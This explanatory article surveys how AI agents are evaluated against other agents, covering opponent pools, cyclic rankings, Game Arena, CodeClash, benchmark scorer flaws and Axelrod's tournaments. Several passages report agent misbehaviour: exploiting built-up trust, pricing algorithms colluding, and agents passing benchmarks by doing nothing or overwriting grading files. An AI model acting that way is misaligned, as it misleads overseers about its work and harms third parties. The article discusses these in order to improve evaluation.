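# Testing AI agents against other agents: how opponents, scoring and trust measures shape the results

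## What it means to test an agent against other agents

Multi-agent evaluation tests an AI system by putting it into a game, negotiation, market or shared task with other AI systems and recording what happens. Most systems tested today are large language models, and the results are win rates, ratings, earnings or rates of cooperation. Programs have long played each other at chess, Go and poker, but evaluators now also ask language models to haggle, share a fishery or work out which player is lying.

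Part of the appeal of testing agents against each other is that ordinary benchmarks, which are fixed lists of questions with known answers, become less useful over time. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform on which language models play each other at chess, poker and the party game Werewolf. The paper gives two reasons for building it. Leading models score close to the maximum on fixed lists, which then no longer separate them, and the questions leak into training data. When the opponents are other models, the test gets harder as models improve.

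Replacing a fixed problem with another agent changes what the test measures. A maths problem is equally hard whoever attempts it and however often, but another agent reacts, so its behaviour is part of the test. In Game Arena's poker matches, the organisers run every shuffled sequence of 100 hands twice, swapping the models' seats and cards the second time so that both face the same deals. The models still end up in different situations, because they bet differently and draw different conclusions about each other from earlier hands.

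Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests*, make the same point with animals. Lions are good at predicting and chasing zebras, but may be worse with other prey. The paper concludes that social ability is relative, so nobody can measure it without first specifying the other agents. *Evolving in the Agent Jungle via History-Informed Opponent Awareness* (2026) calls evaluation unreliable when those other agents are also learning. Its remedy is to have the old and new versions of an agent each play the same frozen snapshots of earlier opponents, from the same random starting conditions.

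### The basic terms

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | A language model or other trained system together with the program that lets it observe and act | A driver together with the car |
| Harness | The program around a model that supplies its prompts, memory, tools and handling of invalid moves | The car: windscreen, pedals, warning buzzer |
| Episode | One complete game, negotiation or simulation, from start to final score | The sale of a used bicycle, from first offer to handshake or walking away |
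| Counterpart | Any other agent in the episode, whether opponent or partner | The buyer, from the seller's side |
| Zero-sum | One side's gain is exactly the other's loss | Two diners splitting a bill: what one saves, the other pays |
| Mixed-motive | Interests partly agree and partly conflict | Flatmates who all want a clean kitchen and would each rather someone else cleaned it |
| Self-play | Copies of one agent fill every seat | Playing both sides of a chessboard alone |
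| Cross-play | Agents built or trained separately meet in one episode | Joining a football match with strangers |

The harness determines how much an illegal move hurts a model's result. In Game Arena's chess matches, the model receives the position and move history as text, without a list of legal moves, and must return one legal move. If it proposes an illegal one, it receives only a notice that the move is invalid, and after four failed attempts it loses the game. In poker, the harness converts a second consecutive illegal action into a check or a fold and play continues, so the model loses at most that hand.

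So a chess result applies to the model combined with this particular program. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* that evaluators should declare whether they are comparing models or complete agents. Running several models inside one harness supports a claim about the models, while entering complete agents, each with its own harness, supports a claim about the agents. Neither result shows that the ranking would hold under other conditions.

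### A score needs an opponent pool

The basic quantity in this kind of evaluation is an average. Write *u*(*a*, *c*) for the payoff that agent *a* can expect in an episode with counterpart *c*, averaged over the luck of the deal and the randomness in both agents. Write *w*(*c*) for the share of matches against *c*, with the shares adding up to 1. Then the score of *a* is

$$S(a) = \sum_{c} w(c)\, u(a, c).$$

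In a game with more than two players, *c* stands for the whole line-up of other players. The opponent pool is the set of counterparts and their shares. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo use a broader version that also averages over a weighted set of environments.

A score without a stated pool leaves half of this formula blank. Suppose agent A beats a weak opponent every time and a strong one in 20% of games, while agent B beats them in 70% and 45% of games. If the two opponents get equal shares, A wins 60% overall and B 57.5%. If the strong opponent gets three quarters of the matches, A drops to 40% and B leads with about 51%. Neither agent has changed in any way. (The order flips where the weak opponent's share falls below about 45%.)

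*RuleSmith* (2026) uses language models to balance the rules of a strategy game. Its prompted agents won 100% of their games in every listed configuration, from either side of the board, against an opponent that picked uniformly at random among the legal moves. The paper presents this result only as a lower bound on the quality of play, which seems right. But the two models it tested, one with about 8 billion parameters and one with about 2 billion, both scored 100%, so the result can't show whether one plays better than the other.

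Fixed benchmarks also have weights, because somebody decides how many questions of each type to include. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) therefore treat tasks and opponents as the same kind of object, and warn that too many near-identical tasks or opponents will bias an average. A round robin, in which every agent meets every other equally often, gives each opponent equal weight, but someone still has to choose the entrants. The Game Arena poker tournament had ten models, and each of the 45 pairings played 20,000 hands. Each model's result is its average against the other nine, which the organisers picked in February 2026.

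### Why "the best agent" may not exist

One might hope that the pool affects only the size of the scores and leaves the order alone. Sometimes it does. Suppose each agent has a single strength *f*, and payoffs are differences in strength, *u*(*a*, *c*) = *f*(*a*) − *f*(*c*). Substituting this into the formula gives

$$S(a) = f(a) - \sum_{c} w(c)\, f(c).$$

The second term is the same for every agent that faces the pool, so the ranking follows *f* whatever the shares are. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) call such games transitive in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*. They prove that every two-player zero-sum game with symmetric roles splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part, in which wins against some agents are offset by losses against others. They add that few games are purely transitive or purely cyclic.

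Rock-paper-scissors is purely cyclic. Take three agents that always play rock, always paper and always scissors, and count a win as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1. If the pool contains them in shares *r*, *p* and *s*, the scores are

- rock: *s* − *p*
- paper: *r* − *s*
- scissors: *p* − *r*

In a pool with equal shares of rock, paper and scissors, all three score zero. If half the pool is rock and the other two make up a quarter each, paper leads with 0.25. If half is scissors instead, rock leads. Which of the three is best therefore depends on their shares of the pool.

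In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that picks among the three moves at random averages zero against every pool of opponents, so nobody beats it on average. It also averages zero against an opponent that always plays rock, while an agent that always plays paper would win every round. The "best" agent can mean the one that is hardest to beat or the one that scores highest against a given pool, and in this example those are different agents.

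A small pool can also hide the problem. An evaluator who tests only rock and paper will find that paper always wins and may well conclude that it is the stronger agent. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues point out that an agent that looks dominated could always be part of a cycle whose other members nobody has tested yet. Cycles also occur in more complex games. The 2018 paper describes one among three Go programs, which a single rating per program cannot represent.

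### Strength, reliability and trust

Reports on multi-agent tests often don't separate three questions: how strong an agent is, how reliably it behaves, and how much other agents do or should depend on it. The formula above measures only the agent's strength.

Evaluators who want to measure strength usually give the agent a goal. Game Arena's poker prompt, for example, tells the model to maximise its expected winnings, because it might otherwise protect its bankroll or play to entertain. Setting the goal makes scores comparable, but it also removes most of the evidence about propensity, which is what an agent tends to do unprompted rather than what it can do. A model that lies well in the game Werewolf has shown that it can deceive when the rules call for it, but this is little evidence of whether it would deceive a business partner.

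Reliability concerns the spread around the average and what happens in the bad cases. Picture two negotiating agents, one of which gains 50 euros on every sale while the other gains 100 on half of them and nothing on the rest. Their expected payoff is identical, and most people would not want to hire them on identical terms. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) breaks reliability into four parts:

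- consistency: whether repeated runs under the same conditions give the same behaviour
- robustness: whether performance degrades gracefully when conditions change
- predictability: whether the system can recognise when it is likely to fail
- safety: how severe the consequences are when it does

According to the paper, better capability does not automatically bring better reliability, so evaluators need to measure reliability separately. This is harder when other agents are involved, because repeating a test under the same conditions requires the same counterpart to behave in the same way. If an agent's results vary from run to run, the other agent may be the cause.

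Trust is an agent's willingness to depend on a counterpart that could let it down. Trustworthiness is how reliably an agent does what those who depend on it expect.

An agent's trust may not match its counterpart's trustworthiness, since it may rely on a cheat or refuse to rely on an honest partner. The aim is calibrated trust, which rises and falls with the counterpart's trustworthiness. High payoffs are not evidence of calibrated trust. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo, for example, define social intelligence by performance and deliberately leave out traits such as generosity, so an agent could score very well on their measure by exploiting everyone it meets.

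Counting cooperative moves is not enough either. *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that cooperates for several rounds and then exploits the trust it has built at the critical moment, which would still leave it with a very high cooperation rate. The benchmark, which consists of 24 mixed-motive games, therefore records the agents' written reasons and messages as well as their moves. In a comparison of 11 language models with 50 human participants, the top models could beat the humans on task outcomes, but the humans were markedly more consistent across moves, reasons and messages. I would not put too much weight on the part about reasons.

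Claude Opus 4.5 scored them and was also one of the models under test. A written reason for a move may not be what produced it.

### Three ways groups of agents go wrong

Strength, reliability and trustworthiness describe single agents, but a group can fail even when each member looks fine alone. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts such failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, based on whether people want the agents to cooperate and how closely the agents' goals agree.

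Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but fail to reach it. The standard example is driving, where everyone can keep left or everyone can keep right, but mixing the two causes collisions. Hammond and colleagues tested a small version of this problem with two copies of GPT-3.5, now a very old model. They trained one on the American rule of pulling to the right for emergency vehicles and the other on an Indian convention of pulling to the left. Without this training, the models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations (5%). With it, they failed in 31 of 40 (77.5%). Because the researchers deliberately trained the models on conflicting rules, the results show that such failures can happen but don't measure how common they are. Tests for miscoordination use cooperative tasks in cross-play. Self-play would have missed this failure because two copies of the American-trained model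 both pull to the right.

Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" to mean any outcome in a mixed-motive situation that could have been better for at least one agent without being worse for another. An overfished lake counts, even if the agents never quarrelled. Evaluators look for conflict with bargaining games and social dilemmas, in which each agent gains by taking more but all lose if everyone does. GovSim, a 2024 test, had language models share a fishery, a pasture and a limit on pollution. Hammond and colleagues report that even the most advanced of the 15 models tested sustained the resource in only 54% of cases.

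Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, usually at the expense of a third party. Hammond and colleagues cite the German petrol market, where stations began to adopt adaptive pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors. The researchers who studied it took this as a sign that the algorithms had adapted their pricing to collude. Evaluators test for collusion by watching whether prices in simulated markets rise above the competitive level, and by checking for hidden messages between agents. There are also dedicated audits, such as *Colosseum* (2026), which targets collusion inside systems whose agents are supposed to cooperate.

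Collusion tests reverse the usual scoring. High joint earnings are a success in the fishery but a warning sign in the petrol market, so a cooperation rate is hard to interpret unless the evaluator has said whether cooperation was wanted. Hammond and colleagues expect progress in general ability to reduce miscoordination, but they note that conflict and collusion may get worse as agents become more capable, because those problems come from the agents' own incentives.

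Many popular test suites are poorly suited to finding failures of cooperation. Players in a two-player zero-sum game have nothing to gain by cooperating, so these games cannot reveal such failures. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a suite of ten games for ranking language models. Seven are two-player zero-sum games such as chess, checkers and poker. One is a bargaining game, which can reveal conflict. The other two are team games, but each team is made up of copies of a single model, so they test how well a model coordinates with itself.

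## How the test environments are built and scored

The software behind a multi-agent test enforces the rules, controls what each agent sees, carries messages, turns agents' text into moves, arranges the matches and converts outcomes into scores. A mistake in any of these can look like a difference between agents.

Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, built Game Arena. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues publish its code, prompts and game records, so outsiders can check each step. These checks matter because Google's own models compete in Game Arena and lead in two of its three games.

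### The rules engine

Every game in Game Arena has a specification and a program that runs it. The specification lists what players observe, which actions they may take and how they are rewarded. The program checks each move, updates the game and determines when it is over. After every turn, the program saves the complete game state, the move and any explanation the model gave.

Werewolf, unlike chess, has many versions, and the choice of version affects who wins. Game Arena's version has eight players: two werewolves against a Seer, a Doctor and four ordinary villagers. Each night the werewolves pick a victim, the Seer learns one player's role and the Doctor protects one player. Each day the survivors talk and then vote on whom to expel. The village wins by expelling both werewolves, and the werewolves win once there are as many of them as players on the other side.

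Under the usual rules, the village is very hard to beat if the Seer reveals itself at once and the Doctor protects it every night. The organisers put Gemini 3 Pro Preview in all eight seats and ran 500 games under each of four rule sets. The village won 73.4% of games under the usual rules and 56.7% under the version they adopted. Forbidding the Doctor to protect itself made almost no difference (72.4%). The biggest drop, to 60.6%, came when the organisers fixed the speaking and voting order and also stopped choosing a random victim after a tied vote. They made both changes at once, so the separate effect of each is unknown. Because these games used only one model, the balance may be different for others.

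### What each agent sees and says

Chess players can see the whole board, but poker players see only their own cards and the shared ones during a hand. Game Arena's organisers reveal both players' cards after each hand, even if one player folded, so that models can learn each other's habits faster. In ordinary poker, a successful bluff usually stays secret, so skill at reading opponents in Game Arena may not carry over to ordinary games.

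Neither chess nor poker has a message channel. Werewolf has three kinds, which the program manages by keeping one log of events and marking each entry with who may see it:

- public: the daytime discussion, and the role of anyone who leaves the game
- team: the werewolves' votes at night, where the second werewolf sees the first one's choice
- private: what the Seer learns

The model returns its reasoning and its action in separate fields, and only the action reaches the other players. Otherwise, a model playing a werewolf would reveal its role to the villagers whenever it reasoned about how to deceive them.

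### One chess game, from prompt to result

The paper prints a prompt from late in a chess game. White has only a king, on h3. Black has a king on f3, a rook on f5 and a pawn on b5, and it is Black's turn. The prompt includes both the list of moves and the position in a standard shorthand, because some earlier models struggled to read the shorthand but could follow the list. It ends with instructions to reason step by step, choose the strongest legal move and finish with a line in a fixed format.

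The chess harness corrects small slips in notation, so it accepts "Rh5" when the model leaves the checkmate symbol off "Rh5#". It does not correct illegal moves, and some models propose far more of these than others. The best-performing Gemini model needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game on average, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 needed more than five and often more than ten. In games with many retries, only about 10 to 20% of the retries came in the first half of the game, probably because models have memorised common openings. The chess rating therefore partly measures whether a model can keep track of the board.

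The program then records the result. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Each pair of models plays 40 games, 20 with each colour, for a total of 2,200 games among the eleven models. The organisers fit all the ratings to these results at once using the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that each agent has a single latent strength. Only the differences between ratings are meaningful, so the organisers set the weakest model's rating to 0.

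### Three games, three rankings

The other two games need different scores.

| | Chess | Poker | Werewolf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players per game | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Models tested | 11 | 10 | 8 |
| Hidden information | None | The opponent's cards | The other players' roles |
| Matches | 40 games per pair | 20,000 hands per pair | 31,472 games in total |
| Score | Rating from wins and draws | Big blinds won per 100 hands | Rating from win rates in each role |

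Each player starts every hand with 200 chips, and the big blind, a forced bet, is 2 chips. GPT-5.2 came first, winning 46.6 big blinds per 100 hands, or a little under one chip per hand.

Counting chips gives different results from counting wins. Grok 4 came third on chips but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. It earned much of its total from lopsided matchups, such as the one against GPT-5 mini, where it won 90% of matches. By contrast, o3 lost only one of its nine pairings. GPT-5 mini, a weak entrant, accounted for about two thirds of the losing models' total losses, so it supplied most of the chips that the others won.

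A plain win rate would be misleading in Werewolf, because a model's chances depend on its role and its teammates. The organisers start from *v*(*m*, *r*), the share of games that model *m* won in role *r*. They then imagine a game in which player A picks a model *a*, player B picks a model *b*, and a third player picks the role *r*. The payoffs are

$$u_A = v(a, r) - v(b, r), \qquad u_B = -u_A, \qquad u_{\text{role}} = |u_A|.$$

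The third player therefore looks for roles in which the two models differ most. The organisers solve for an equilibrium that spreads its weight over as many models and roles as possible, and rate each model by its average result against the model-and-role pairs in that equilibrium. They also reduce the influence of roles with noisy win rates. An Elo rating and two voting methods give the same ranking of the eight models.

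Some simpler measures of behaviour were useless. All models voted successfully close to 100% of the time, because capable models converge on a target during the discussion. Key roles survived about 50% of the time for most models, and measuring survival also penalises a player that sacrifices itself to help its team win.

Eight models played all three games:

| Model | Chess rating | Poker (big blinds per 100 hands) | Werewolf rating |
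|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1325 | −15.2 | 0.10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1297 | 5.5 | −0.36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | 46.6 | −1.12% |
| Grok 4 | 773 | 27.1 | −5.28% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 632 | −19.2 | −5.23% |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | −94.9 | −6.78% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | 17.6 | −1.31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | 12.8 | −3.67% |

The best chess player in this table lost money at poker, while the two Claude models, which ranked lowest at chess, made a profit. The rank correlation calculated from these scores is about 0.02 between chess and poker, 0.21 between poker and Werewolf, and 0.62 between chess and Werewolf, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Eight models are too few for precise correlations, but the three games clearly don't give a single ranking of "strategic ability".

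The columns differ in their prompts as well as their games. The poker prompt recommends a strategy and includes the history of up to 100 hands, while the chess prompt gives no strategic advice. When the organisers started chess games from 20 popular openings, only the top two models swapped places in the ranking.

### Competing through code

In Game Arena the models choose every move themselves, whereas in *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) they write programs that play for them. CodeClash has six arenas, including a snake game on a grid, tank combat and poker.

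A tournament between two models lasts 15 rounds. In each round, a model has up to 30 turns to inspect and edit its program's code by running commands in a terminal. The two programs then compete, and the system copies the logs into both models' folders. A model keeps no memory between rounds except what it has saved in its folder, and neither model can see the other's code. The program with the higher score wins the round, and an invalid program forfeits it. The model that wins more rounds wins the tournament. If they are tied, the model that won a round most recently wins.

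Eight models took part, and each of the 28 pairs met ten times in every arena, for a total of 1,680 tournaments and 25,200 rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall rating (1389), followed by GPT-5 (1360) and o3 (1343), while Qwen3 Coder came last (952). The order again depended on the game, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came only fourth at poker.

GPT-5 mini came second in CodeClash's poker arena, ahead of o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but finished last at poker in Game Arena, far behind the same two models. The results aren't strictly comparable because the opponents and formats differ, but writing a good poker program and playing poker well may be quite different skills.

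Yang and colleagues also conclude that models adapt badly after a defeat. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of rounds overall but less than a third of those after a loss. Some of that gap would appear even if models adapted well, because losses tend to come against stronger opponents. Comparing rounds after wins and after losses against the same opponent would help separate the two explanations.

A variant of the test gives better evidence about how models use information. It let three models read their opponent's code from the previous round. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 99.3% of rounds and won 53.2%, slightly less than without access. GPT-5 read the code in only 12.8% of rounds and won 74.6%. More information about an opponent evidently did not guarantee better play.

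Claude Sonnet 4.5 won no rounds against a program written by a human expert. The researchers also built ladders of 58 and 264 human-written programs for two of the arenas, and no model they tested reached the top of either. All the models tested were from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

### Rules or a judge

Both platforms use rules to decide winners, so the same record always produces the same score, and persuasive writing doesn't affect whether a position is checkmate. But rules can score only what their designers defined in advance. For example, the CodeClash rules determine which program won, but not whether the model understood why.

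Yang and colleagues used GPT-5 as a judge to read the records and answer set questions about them. GPT-5 judged that, for every model outside the Claude Sonnet family, in more than 65% of rounds the edits were supported by neither logs nor tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tested its changes in 56% of rounds, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in about a fifth. The researchers checked the judge against human labels on 100 records, a sensible precaution, particularly since GPT-5 was also one of the competitors.

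Judges are hard to avoid when the question is whether an agent lied, explained itself properly or treated a partner fairly, but they have known biases. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues note that judges favour long answers and flattery and apply inconsistent standards, and that human judges have these problems too. A judge may also favour whichever of two answers comes first. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a paper on generating automatic checkers for agents' work, guards against this in its pairwise tests by showing each pair in both orders. It counts the verdict as correct only if it matches the human preference both times.

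A judge's accuracy also varies by subject, so a good record on one kind of task doesn't guarantee accuracy on another. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) recommend a trial run that measures the judge's accuracy, its consistency with itself and its agreement with people. They also want judges to resist manipulation by agents.

A combination often makes sense: rules for the outcome, and a tested judge for the conduct that the rules can't capture.

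### When doing nothing earns a pass

Scoring by rules can fail badly too. Zhu and colleagues audited ten widely used agent benchmarks for two kinds of flaw. A benchmark lacks *task validity* if an agent can succeed without the ability the task is meant to test, or fail despite having it. It lacks *outcome validity* if the scorer passes bad work or rejects good work. Seven of the ten had problems with task validity, and seven had problems with outcome validity.

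In τ-bench (pronounced "tau-bench"), an agent serves a simulated customer. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse them. For these requests, the scorer checks whether the company's database is unchanged at the end, so an agent that returns empty replies also passes.

Such requests make up 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. The empty agent therefore scored 38% on the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent based on GPT-4o. The 38% applies only to the airline tasks, though people sometimes quote it for the whole benchmark.

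The audit found other ways for agents to score without doing the work. In SWE-Lancer, a test of freelance programming, agents could overwrite the files used to grade them and score 100% without solving any tasks. In WebArena, a test of website use, a language-model judge accepted empty replies on tasks whose correct answer was "N/A", so adding a judge does not guarantee that empty replies will fail.

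Faulty scoring can also penalise good agents. In OSWorld, a test of computer use, website changes since the benchmark's release had broken 13 of 46 browser tasks, lowering one agent's score on that section by 28 percentage points. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that the pass rate on one task in Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, rose from 5% to 80% after repairs. On another task, the pass rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7% because the old checker was missing its answer key and accepted outputs that the repaired checker rejects.

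### Has anyone fixed it?

The flaw in τ-bench that lets agents pass by doing nothing appears to survive in its successors. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, has released two, the latest on 18 March 2026 according to Barres, one of their developers. Sierra's announcement, *𝜏³-Bench*, describes corrected answers, clearer tasks and stricter scoring, many of them prompted by outside audits, but does not mention this flaw.

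The Princeton HAL leaderboard's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks. It drops the other 24 because they have wrong answer keys or unclear instructions.

The most direct evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who ran agents of known quality through the official scorer of the second version, τ²-bench. For each task they tried the reference solution, an attempt that did nothing, harmless variations on the correct solution, and near misses with one step missing or one detail wrong. The scorer judged every attempt correctly on 89 of the 146 airline and banking tasks. On another 33, it correctly failed the attempt that did nothing but accepted at least one near miss. On 23 airline tasks, it gave full marks for doing nothing. The banking tasks were added in the March 2026 release, so Zhang and colleagues probably tested the version that includes Sierra's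 fixes.

Again, this is because the correct solution to these tasks changes nothing in the database, and the scorer has nothing else to check. The benchmark can also use a language model to assess what the agent said, but none of the tasks counts that assessment towards the score. Checking whether the agent told the customer why the request was impossible would distinguish a proper refusal from silence.

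Evaluators of games and negotiations can use this method by entering an agent that does nothing. In Game Arena's Werewolf, a model whose replies repeatedly fail to parse forfeits its turn but stays in the game. A silent villager would therefore still win whenever its teammates found the werewolves, so testing one would show how much of a model's win rate comes from its team.

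## How the choice of opponents changes the result

Even with a flawless scorer, a result depends on who else took part. Suppose agent X beats weak opponents 95% of the time and strong ones 40% of the time, while agent Y beats them 80% and 55% of the time. Their overall win rates depend on the mix:

| Share of weak opponents | X wins | Y wins |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 84% | 75% |
| 50% | 67.5% | 67.5% |
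| 20% | 51% | 60% |

If the evaluator publishes the four original percentages, readers can work out the result for whatever mix they expect to meet.

Few evaluators set the mix directly. They choose a kind of opponent, and the mix follows from that.

### Bots, reference models and copies

Scripted bots are programs that play by fixed rules. They cost almost nothing to run and never change, so an evaluator can compare this year's scores with last year's. Many are weak, though, and a test against weak bots would favour X.

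*A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026) tests language models on ten strategy board games and uses three bots as reference points. One moves at random, one follows rules of thumb and one searches ahead. Each bot plays 60 three-player matches against pairs of language models, with the same opponents, seats and starting conditions as the other bots. Their scores show roughly where random or rule-based play would rank among the models.

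Bots can also be strong opponents. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,920 programs that people wrote for twelve games in a university competition. AI agents write their own programs and try to climb the rankings, while the human programs and their ratings stay fixed. Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code reached first place in six games, and none of the seven model-and-harness combinations did so in the other six games. This is still much better than the 2025 models did in CodeClash, where they never reached the top of a human ladder, although the games are different.

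A frozen pool gives every agent the same opponents, but these agents could also practise against it. Each could request up to 16 full evaluations, which report the result against every program in the pool, and its best official score counted. First place therefore shows that an agent can write a program that beats these particular opponents. Testing with a new pool would show how much of that skill applies to other opponents.

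Some evaluators use a single reference model as the opponent. *SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) compares the opponents used in earlier game benchmarks. LLMArena used GPT-3.5 and tested models on only one side of its hidden-role game. MAgIC used GPT-4 and tested both sides. AvalonBench used bots, and Werewolf Arena mostly matched models from the same family. A single reference opponent keeps the test cheap and the scores comparable, but every score depends on how that opponent plays. If the reference model gives in early when bargaining, for example, stubborn agents will look like skilled negotiators.

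Self-play needs no outside opponent, but in a symmetric zero-sum game it can't measure strength, because every agent scores 50% against its own copies. Where the sides have different roles, self-play shows which side a model wins with more often, but that may not hold against other opponents. In He and colleagues' version of Werewolf, GPT-5-mini's werewolves won 37% of games against GPT-5-mini villagers and 89% against other models' villagers.

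The likely reason is that GPT-5-mini is unusually good at finding werewolves. As a villager, it cast 77% of its daytime votes for werewolves, compared with 16% for the smallest model in the test. In He and colleagues' self-play games, the werewolves' win rate ranged from 37% to 90% depending on the model. Game Arena's Werewolf rules may well favour one side, then, when the players are models other than the one the organisers used to balance them.

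A round robin avoids relying on a single opponent. *Orak* (2025), a benchmark of twelve video games, held one for eight models in the fighting game Street Fighter III. Minitron-8B, a small model, came first, although it had not led in the paper's main results. The paper suggests this is because hostile actions by another agent change the game. The result could also be due to chance, because each pair of models played only one best-of-three match.

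### Axelrod's tournaments

In 1979, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit programs for a round-robin tournament of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player always scores more in a single round by defecting, but two players who keep cooperating score three times as much as two who keep defecting.

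Fourteen programs entered, and Axelrod added one that chose at random. Every program played 200 rounds against each of the others and against a copy of itself, and the highest total score won. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move, came first. Axelrod then published an analysis and held a second tournament with 63 programs, and tit-for-tat won again. Many readers took this as evidence that tit-for-tat is a good strategy in general.

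Tit-for-tat can never outscore its partner within a match, because it defects only after its partner has defected. It won the tournament by drawing or narrowly losing many high-scoring matches, so its total score depends heavily on which partners it meets.

*Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) re-examines the scores from Axelrod's first tournament. Eight of the 15 programs were "nice", meaning that they never defected first. They all scored about 600 points against each other, so their order depended on how they scored against the other seven programs. Two of those seven, by Downing and Graaskamp, influenced the order so much that Axelrod called them kingmakers. Tit-for-tat scored 597 against each of them, while most of the other nice programs scored far less.

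Because every match involves only two programs, it is easy to recalculate the ranking without the kingmakers:

| Field | Winner | Winner's average per match | Tit-for-tat's average | Tit-for-tat's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 programs | Tit-for-tat | 504.5 | 504.5 | 1st |
| Without Graaskamp | Tideman and Chieruzzi | 514.1 | 497.9 | 2nd |
| Without Downing | Nydegger | 509.3 | 497.9 | 2nd |
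| Without either | Nydegger | 515.2 | 490.3 | 8th |

If either of two people had not entered, then, the best-known result in this field would have had a different winner.

Rapoport and colleagues changed the format instead. They divided the 15 programs into three groups of five in every possible way, 756,756 in all, and had the three group winners play a final. Tit-for-tat reached the final more often than any other program (42.1% of the time) but won only 11.0% of the tournaments, while Tideman and Chieruzzi's program won 30.0%. The kingmakers, against which tit-for-tat had gained its lead, seldom reached the final, so it usually faced other nice programs there.

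They also ranked the programs by matches won, which put tit-for-tat last with no wins. This part of their case is less convincing, because Axelrod had told entrants to maximise their points, and a player in a prisoner's dilemma can do well without beating anyone. Still, the rankings by points and by wins were practically unrelated (a correlation of −0.10), which shows how much the scoring rule matters. In a 2004 tournament with 223 programs, the correlation was −0.45, so programs that won more matches tended to earn fewer points.

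The original code for the first tournament is lost. A re-creation on the mathematician Vincent Knight's blog, Un peu de math, had yet another winner, an entry by Grofman. The entries to the second tournament survive, and Knight, Campbell and colleagues reran that tournament 25,000 times in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025). Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the runs and an entry by Otto Borufsen about 31%.

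The field in the second tournament suited tit-for-tat. Entrants knew how the first tournament had ended, and many designed programs to cooperate with tit-for-tat. On average, the programs cooperated in 75% of rounds. Knight and colleagues then tried adding newcomers from a library of 209 other strategies. With one to four newcomers, tit-for-tat still won between 61% and 85% of the simulated tournaments, depending on how many joined. When all 209 joined, the highest-ranked original entry, Borufsen's, came 16th. Algorithms had trained most of the strategies that ranked above it, and these seem to have done well partly by exploiting weaker programs.

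In the second tournament, tit-for-tat's victory depended much less on exactly who entered than it had in the first, because a few extra entrants carry little weight in a field of 63. But even a large round robin only samples the people who chose to enter, and the entrants here had all read the same analysis. Entrants can also give a strategy more weight by submitting several copies of it.

### Ten models in 22 games

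SocialGym, a benchmark by He and colleagues, applies the round robin to language models on a larger scale. Ten models played 22 games over 4,588 episodes. Three were OpenAI models (GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini), and the other seven were open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. None was among the strongest models of 2026.

The schedule balances opponents and roles and excludes self-play. In two-player games, each pair of models meets equally often. In team games, one model fills all the seats on a team, and each pair plays both sides. In free-for-all games, every seat goes to a different model. Each game's rules determine the score, and the researchers fit Bradley–Terry ratings to the results of 18 competitive games. They separately report the other four games, which test cooperation and coordination.

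GPT-5-mini came first overall and GPT-4o second. The order changed a great deal between types of game, as the correlations with the overall ranking show:

| Type of game | Rated games | Example | Correlation with overall ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden roles | 6 | Werewolves | 0.96 |
| Social strategy | 2 | Survivor | 0.85 |
| Simple repeated choices | 4 | Prisoner's dilemma | 0.55 |
| Bluffing | 4 | Liar's dice | 0.47 |
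| Economic | 2 | Bargaining | 0.04 |

Noise alone would lower these correlations, so He and colleagues randomly split the data for each type in half and checked how well the halves agreed. If the types differed from the overall ranking only through noise, the last three correlations should have been about 0.94, 0.95 and 0.82. The differences are therefore real, but the economic result is less certain because those two games clearly separated GPT-5-mini from the rest but could not separate any other pair of models, so much of that order is close to a tie.

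Smaller models sometimes played better than larger ones. In the bluffing games, the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 came third and the 27-billion-parameter version came last. Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model and the worst overall, ranked first in three games. One was Sheriff of Nottingham, in which merchants try to smuggle goods past an inspector and may offer a bribe. Bags that came with a bribe contained contraband 85% of the time, and Qwen3-1.7B inspected 84% of them. GPT-5-mini usually accepted the bribe and inspected only 20%.

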